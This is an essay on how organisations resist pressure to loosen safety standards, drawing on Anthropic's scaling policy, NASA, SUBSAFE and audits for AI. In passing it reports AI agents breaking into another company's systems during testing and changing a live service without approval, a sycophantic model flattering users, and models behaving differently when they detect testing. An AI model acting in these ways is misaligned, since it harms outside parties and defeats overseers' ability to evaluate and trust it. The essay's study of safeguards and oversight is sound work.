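Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026, and the policy's change log shows that some revisions strengthened it. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations not covered by its promises about competitors, although it called this mostly a clarification. Later that month it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers.

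Other revisions were less reassuring. Version 3.0 had promised to share the complete risk reports with all staff with regular clearance, so that they could object if the public version left out too much. In July Anthropic narrowed this to at least 200 employees. It said that some details were too sensitive to share more widely in a fast-growing company, and that other staff would still see a version with few omissions. This may be good security, but fewer people will be able to notice a misleading omission.

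The same revision changed the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had intended it to apply when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. It now says a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace constant. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which it admits is hard to define. A reader cannot easily tell whether such a change corrects a bad definition or delays an inconvenient finding.

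Barkett and colleagues proposed distinguishing learning from the normalisation of deviance by checking whether companies loosen their safety policies over time, especially after a competitor acts. Anthropic's record fits both descriptions. The company weakened its promises about future safeguards and cited competitors as a reason, but it also kept its existing safeguards, published more about its risks, and based part of the change on what it had learned about the limits of its tests. Better evidence will come when Anthropic must decide whether to delay an important release for a precaution it is able to take.

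### Precautions before and after harm

Anthropic's strongest evidence of restraint dates from May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It acted without proof that the risk was high, and it still had no such proof nine months later. Anyone who wanted to release a model without the safeguards therefore had to show that the risk was low.

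These precautions took a lot of work. Researchers had to develop classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep them running, and other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. Companies that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the old policy, because it gave busy people in different departments a common goal. He is less certain that the result was worth the effort.

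Even here, Anthropic met its standard partly by building better defences and partly by no longer requiring the hardest one. In the same month, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky also writes that robust protection against employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

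OpenAI, by contrast, promised its stricter launch rules only after it had released the sycophantic update in April 2025 despite a warning. The rules could still prevent a later failure, but they don't show that the company would delay a popular update because of a warning alone.

Decisions made before a launch can also do damage. In the July 2026 incident that Barkett and colleagues cite, OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they broke into another company's systems. A rule that only blocks unsafe launches does not prevent harm during testing, so before a test begins, a company also has to decide what its agents may access and who can stop them.

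The two companies may have decided differently more because of the hazards involved than because of their values. Anthropic had identified the danger of weapons in advance and written down what it would do. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before releasing GPT-4o but had no test for it that could stop a launch. Anthropic's safeguards were also feasible, and the company dropped its general pledge to pause when it expected that it could not put the next set of safeguards in place without pausing for years.

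Successful precautions are also harder to see than failures. If the ASL-3 safeguards prevented an attack, nobody may ever know, but the public saw that OpenAI had to withdraw an update. A count of public incidents would therefore underestimate how often companies show restraint. More informative figures would be how often a company's assessors recommended a delay, how often managers agreed, and how long each delay lasted. Anthropic's risk reports would be a natural place to publish these figures because they explain why the company decided to proceed.

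## What helps an organisation resist the pressure

A safety assessor who recommends a delay is in a weak position if the manager whose project she would delay controls her budget. Organisations have tried to protect people like her and to make sure bad news reaches someone who can act on it. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards in controlled trials, so most of the evidence comes from the history of organisations that adopted them.

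### NASA's attempts at an independent safety authority

A safety authority with its own budget and reporting line counters the incentives that weaken the standards for deployment, because the people who judge the risk gain nothing from deployment and don't depend on those who do. NASA has tried to create such an authority since the *Challenger* disaster, with mixed results.

After that accident NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the head of this office had no direct authority, and that safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990 Congress's audit agency found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, and NASA had still not centralised the funding by 2003.

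In 1996 NASA began handing the shuttle's operations to a single contractor. It cut its own mandatory inspections by more than half and relied more on reviews and statistics. An outside panel concluded that year that the change had created no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed that NASA need three approvals to certify a flight, one of them from an independent safety body. *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

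The Board thought the third key was an imperfect solution, but agreed that an independent body needed the power to stop flight preparations. It also wanted a separate technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", according to the text Spaceflight Now published. Before *Challenger*, NASA's procedure let Lawrence Mulloy waive the launch constraint on his own boosters. Under the Board's proposal, he would have had to persuade someone outside his programme each time.

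NASA first gave this authority to named experts who were paid by headquarters and did not report to programme managers. According to SpaceRef, the group that checked NASA's reforms felt that the agency had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations, though some members criticised NASA's leadership. In 2006 NASA began moving the authority into its existing engineering departments, under the heads of its field centres.

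When Michael Griffin ran NASA, he kept programme managers and technical staff in separate chains of command that met only at the top. Programme managers decided to launch the shuttle mission STS-121, and technical staff appealed because they feared that foam might again come off the fuel tank. Griffin heard the appeal, decided to launch, and the crew returned safely. Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, cites the case as evidence that the process worked. The process did bring the objection to the person in charge, which had not happened with the O-rings. But one safe flight is almost no evidence that Griffin judged the risk correctly, and technical staff could appeal the decision but not block it.

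More recent events suggest that the reforms did not last, or were never enough. In 2024 the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft failed while it was carrying two astronauts on a test flight. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called "decision making and leadership" the most troubling failure at both Boeing and NASA (Michigan Public, 2026). A NASA investigation described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant" and said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused schedule pressure and "decision fatigue". NASASpaceflight (2026) adds that NASA's wish for two different crew vehicles sometimes led people to put the programme's survival before safety. Even so, NASA could still refuse a risk once the fault was plain. It brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home on another spacecraft.

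NASA reorganised again in May 2026. Its associate administrator, who oversees the heads of the field centres, also became chief engineer, and the directorates that run missions now report directly to the administrator. NASA (2026) presents this as a way to protect "autonomy in critical engineering decisions". The engineering and mission chains of command remain separate on paper, and the chief engineer has a higher rank than before. But he now has a second large job, at a time when the agency is also promising to move faster.

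### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, separates these powers more strictly. It began after USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) explained the programme to Congress a few months after the loss of *Columbia*.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were below standard, which implies more than 400 weak joints across the submarine. The Navy never established the exact cause of the sinking, but believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then shorted electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked the air system that should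 have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine.

SUBSAFE certifies only that a submarine will keep water out and can recover if some gets in. The Navy draws a boundary around every part that is critical to these two functions and checks the design, materials, construction and testing of everything inside it. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

The checks depend on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a test result or a weld record that the worker has signed. Without this evidence the Navy cannot certify the work, however well the worker did it. The burden of proof therefore stays with those who want the submarine to sail. At *Thresher*'s overhaul, by contrast, nobody had to show that the other 2,855 joints were sound.

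Three separate offices take part in each certification.

| Office | Its job |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | Delivers the submarine on cost and schedule, and has to comply with the technical standards |
| Technical authority | Sets those standards and decides whether to allow an exception |
| Safety and quality office | Audits everyone who does the work |

The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two present. Any of the three can stop the process until they resolve a problem, and the official must hear dissenting opinions before approving. The Navy reviews the submarine again after sea trials. The separation is limited because all three offices belong to the same command, and the official who certifies new submarines is also in charge of building them.

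A certificate can also lapse. Anyone who opens a certified system has to record the work, sign for it, and show that the system meets the standard again. Critical parts need regular inspections, and auditors visit shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. In annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

### How good is SUBSAFE's record?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years from then until Sullivan's testimony. It lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented that loss. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's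 first 50 years.

This is impressive, but it does not show how much of the improvement was due to SUBSAFE. Submarines in 1915 were far more primitive, and the Navy also changed its designs and operating procedures after 1963. There was no similar fleet without the programme to compare against, and both admirals helped to run SUBSAFE.

The Navy's experience in the 1980s is more informative. In 1984 it ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in 1985 it set up the independent safety and quality office. After the office's audits found discrepancies and several certified components failed, a group of senior experts investigated. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. No certified submarine had sunk, so this drift was not visible in the accident record. The Navy found it by checking for problems, and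 checked more closely after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986.

SUBSAFE therefore gave the Navy a way to notice the normalisation of deviance, but did not make it immune. Nearly thirty years later, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) still listed complacency among the challenges. Sullivan worried that staff cuts would leave too few experienced engineers to do the checking.

### Applying SUBSAFE to AI

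AI models are harder to certify than welded pipe joints, which change slowly. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and even an unchanged model can behave differently when somebody gives it a new tool. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that SUBSAFE relies on fixed requirements and uses probabilities only selectively, for new kinds of risk. No similar set of requirements exists for a model's behaviour. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Some models also behave differently when they detect that somebody is testing them.

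An organisation could instead certify the limits around the model. It can check whether an agent can reach a payment system, whether the off switch works, and whether the logs are complete. The hypothetical hospital could fit its drug pumps with a maximum dose that the software cannot change, and would have to keep signed test results.

The Navy's rule about reopening a certified system may be the most useful part to copy. Under such a rule, a new version of the model, a higher dose limit or an extra permission would cancel the certificate until someone had rechecked the affected safeguards. The engineer who let her agent change a live service without approval would have needed a second person's signature. Bengio and colleagues recommend that evaluation reports record the version, the environment and the task, which would help an organisation see whether old results still apply.

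This would be too slow to apply to every use of AI. SUBSAFE is workable partly because it covers so little, and a company that updates its products daily would have to apply such a rule only to the few functions that can do serious damage. Limits also can't prevent harm from actions they allow. For example, a pump with a safe maximum dose can still give one patient a dose that is safe only for another.

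### The right to stop work

Some employers give every worker the right to stop a job that looks unsafe. This helps because information can get lost on its way up a hierarchy, and the person who sees the danger can act without convincing anyone first. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber let any employee ask for testing to stop.

The right to stop a job helps little if people are reluctant to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this right in 2010, but nobody stopped the job after a pressure test gave worrying results. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died. Stopping a job causes an obvious delay, and nobody can see whether it prevented an accident. A crew can also misread a warning together, as happened on the rig, and see no reason to stop.

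Employers can make it easier for workers to use their right to stop unsafe work by paying them for lost time and thanking those whose alarms turn out to be false. They can also count how often workers use that right. If a large organisation goes a year without anyone stopping work, fear or habit is a more likely explanation than an absence of hazards.

### Dissent and pre-mortems

Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. At NASA, this rule would have required Mulloy to send the engineers' objections to his superiors instead of treating the question as settled. They base the proposal on past disasters in which managers overruled people who had objected through the proper channels, but they cite no trial of it. A manager could still give every objection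 the same stock reply. Written replies are more useful if objectors can appeal and someone later compares the replies with what happened.

Kroll and colleagues want organisations to go further and reward "curmudgeons", people who are critical by temperament. Such people could counter enthusiasm. When people are enthusiastic, often nobody thinks of an objection, so there is none to record. The hospital's head of intensive care, for example, never thought of the kidney patients.

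A pre-mortem might have helped the hospital. Before a project is approved, its team imagines that it has failed badly, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It makes criticism part of the task, so people can raise problems without seeming disloyal. If the hospital's staff had imagined a patient dying of an overdose, someone might have asked which patients clear the drug slowly.

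Some experimental evidence supports the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations of an event when they regarded it as certain to have happened. But longer explanations are not necessarily better, and the experiment did not test whether they lead anyone to cancel a project. A team that holds a pre-mortem after announcing the launch date will probably look for problems it can fix before the launch.

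### Incident reporting

Normalisation of deviance depends on near misses going unexamined. In aviation, the United States has collected reports of near misses since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, so pilots and controllers can report their mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar system for AI.

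It is hard to measure how many accidents reporting systems prevent, because reports may rise when work becomes more dangerous or when people become more honest. Reports of shuttle anomalies fell before both disasters, even though the danger had not fallen. Anonymity can also be weaker than it seems. The 2002 task force warned that some of NASA's procedures might reveal who had raised a concern.

Reporting also achieves nothing if the people who read the reports have already decided the problem is harmless. NASA knew about the foam strikes, but over 22 years its staff had come to regard them as a maintenance issue, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. When engineers wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s damaged wing, managers saw no need for them.

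### Surveys of safety climate

Organisations often measure their safety culture by asking employees how much priority safety gets in practice. Researchers call the employees' shared view the safety climate. If safety climate predicts accidents, a survey could reveal pressure before anyone gets hurt.

Safety climate predicts accidents, but only weakly. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found that a better climate went with more compliance with safety rules and more voluntary safety work. The link with accidents was weaker, and it held up consistently only in studies that measured the climate first and the accidents later. A correlation of 0.25, for example, would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in accidents (0.25²).

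Injuries also affect the safety climate. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries, presumably because people who have seen colleagues hurt think worse of their employer. Of the separate aspects of climate, employees' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

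These studies mostly count falls, cuts and similar injuries, which are common enough to analyse, so they can't show whether a good climate prevents rare disasters. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were on board partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. Employees may also give the answers their managers want, particularly if the survey has a target score. A bad or falling score is a reason to investigate, but a good one is weak evidence of safety.

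### Can good organisation prevent most accidents?

Researchers disagree about how much any of these safeguards can achieve. In the 1980s a Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied how aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station did dangerous work with so few accidents. They attributed this partly to constant training, backup checks, and letting the person closest to a problem make decisions in an emergency. They concluded that good design and management can compensate for human error.

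Charles Perrow thought catastrophic failure inevitable in some complex systems. He doubted that adding safeguards would prevent it, because each one is also another part that can interact with the others. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested his view, and the more optimistic view that safeguards can prevent such failures, against the record of the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to support the optimists, but Sagan found a series of near misses, some of which safeguards had caused. In the 1960s, for example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar base at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 the bomber crashed nearby with nuclear weapons on board. A nuclear detonation could have looked like the attack that the crew was there to report.

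People can also undermine a backup by relying on it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes. If they work independently, 1 per cent of those changes will get past both. If the second trusts the first and so misses half of what the first missed, 5 per cent will.

Both sides have a selection problem. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky, while disaster researchers choose organisations that failed. The Columbia board drew on both. It thought high-reliability research described the culture NASA needed, and feared that managers who believed accidents were inevitable would accept preventable ones. It also warned that extra layers of protection add complexity, and that organisations can't avoid accidents indefinitely.

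SUBSAFE's record supports the optimists' view, although Sagan would have expected the complacency of the 1980s. SUBSAFE also deals with a hazard that engineers understand well. Several AI agents that share files and tools, and react to one another within seconds, are closer to the systems Perrow described. An organisation that copied SUBSAFE's offices for such agents should not expect the same results. It could reduce the danger more directly by restricting the agents' access and adding time between their steps.

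### Safety cases and audits for AI

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Like SUBSAFE, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. It fails when its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case's writers had already believed the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

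An outside audit can test such assumptions if the auditor examines the organisation as well as the product. For example, if tests show that a model flatters users, the auditor would also check who in the company hears about this and whether that person can delay the release. Bengio and colleagues report that such organisational audits "are not common" in AI. They also think that established methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that companies often lack a reason to use those methods.

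Auditors need access, money and independence. Bengio and colleagues report a consensus that deeper access allows better scrutiny, and say that companies could provide it securely but often don't. They suggest that evaluators could even test a model without seeing its inner workings or revealing their tests to the company. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to publish their findings and to get their funding from someone other than the companies they evaluate. Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical, and object to model audits that nobody has shown to reduce harm. Even independent reviewers can miss a growing danger, as did the panel that approved NASA's contracting plan in 1996.

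AI companies and governments proposed or adopted several measures of this kind in 2026. The measures differ in how much they let outsiders learn, but they give outsiders little power to stop a deployment.

| Measure | What it could add | Who can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies | Independent people who see problems early | The company, unless it gives the evaluators a veto |
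| OpenAI's proposal of safety cases for training runs | An argument for safety before training, not only before release | Whoever has the right to reject the case |
| Illinois's audit law | An outside check that does not depend on goodwill | The company, or the state if it has grounds for a legal order; an auditor only reports |
| The voluntary White House accord | Public promises that others can hold companies to | The companies that signed it |
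| The Singapore Consensus | Agreement on what researchers should study | Nobody, since it is a scientific statement and not a policy |

Embedded evaluators could do the most to prevent the loss of information that affected NASA and Boeing, because they would not have to wait for a company's summary. But they might come to share the company's outlook, as Boeing's staff did when they certified aircraft for the regulator. Rotating them and letting them publish without the company's permission would help prevent this.

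OpenAI's proposal would constrain the company only if whoever judges the case can reject it and does not answer to the people who want the training to go ahead. The companies that paused training in 2026 did so voluntarily.

Advisers can influence a decision without the power to veto it. NASA's outside safety panel cannot stop a mission, but in October 2026 it was preparing to recommend that the agency re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a Moon landing, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). NASA can reject the recommendation, but it will know that the warning is public.

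Barkett and colleagues propose a stronger rule for AI. A company would release a system in stages and move to the next stage only with new evidence that the system is safe. Someone who is not responsible for the release could halt it at any point. A cautious company could adopt this rule without waiting for a law. It would have to name the person who can halt a release, pay them from a budget that the product teams do not control, and publish how often they use that power.
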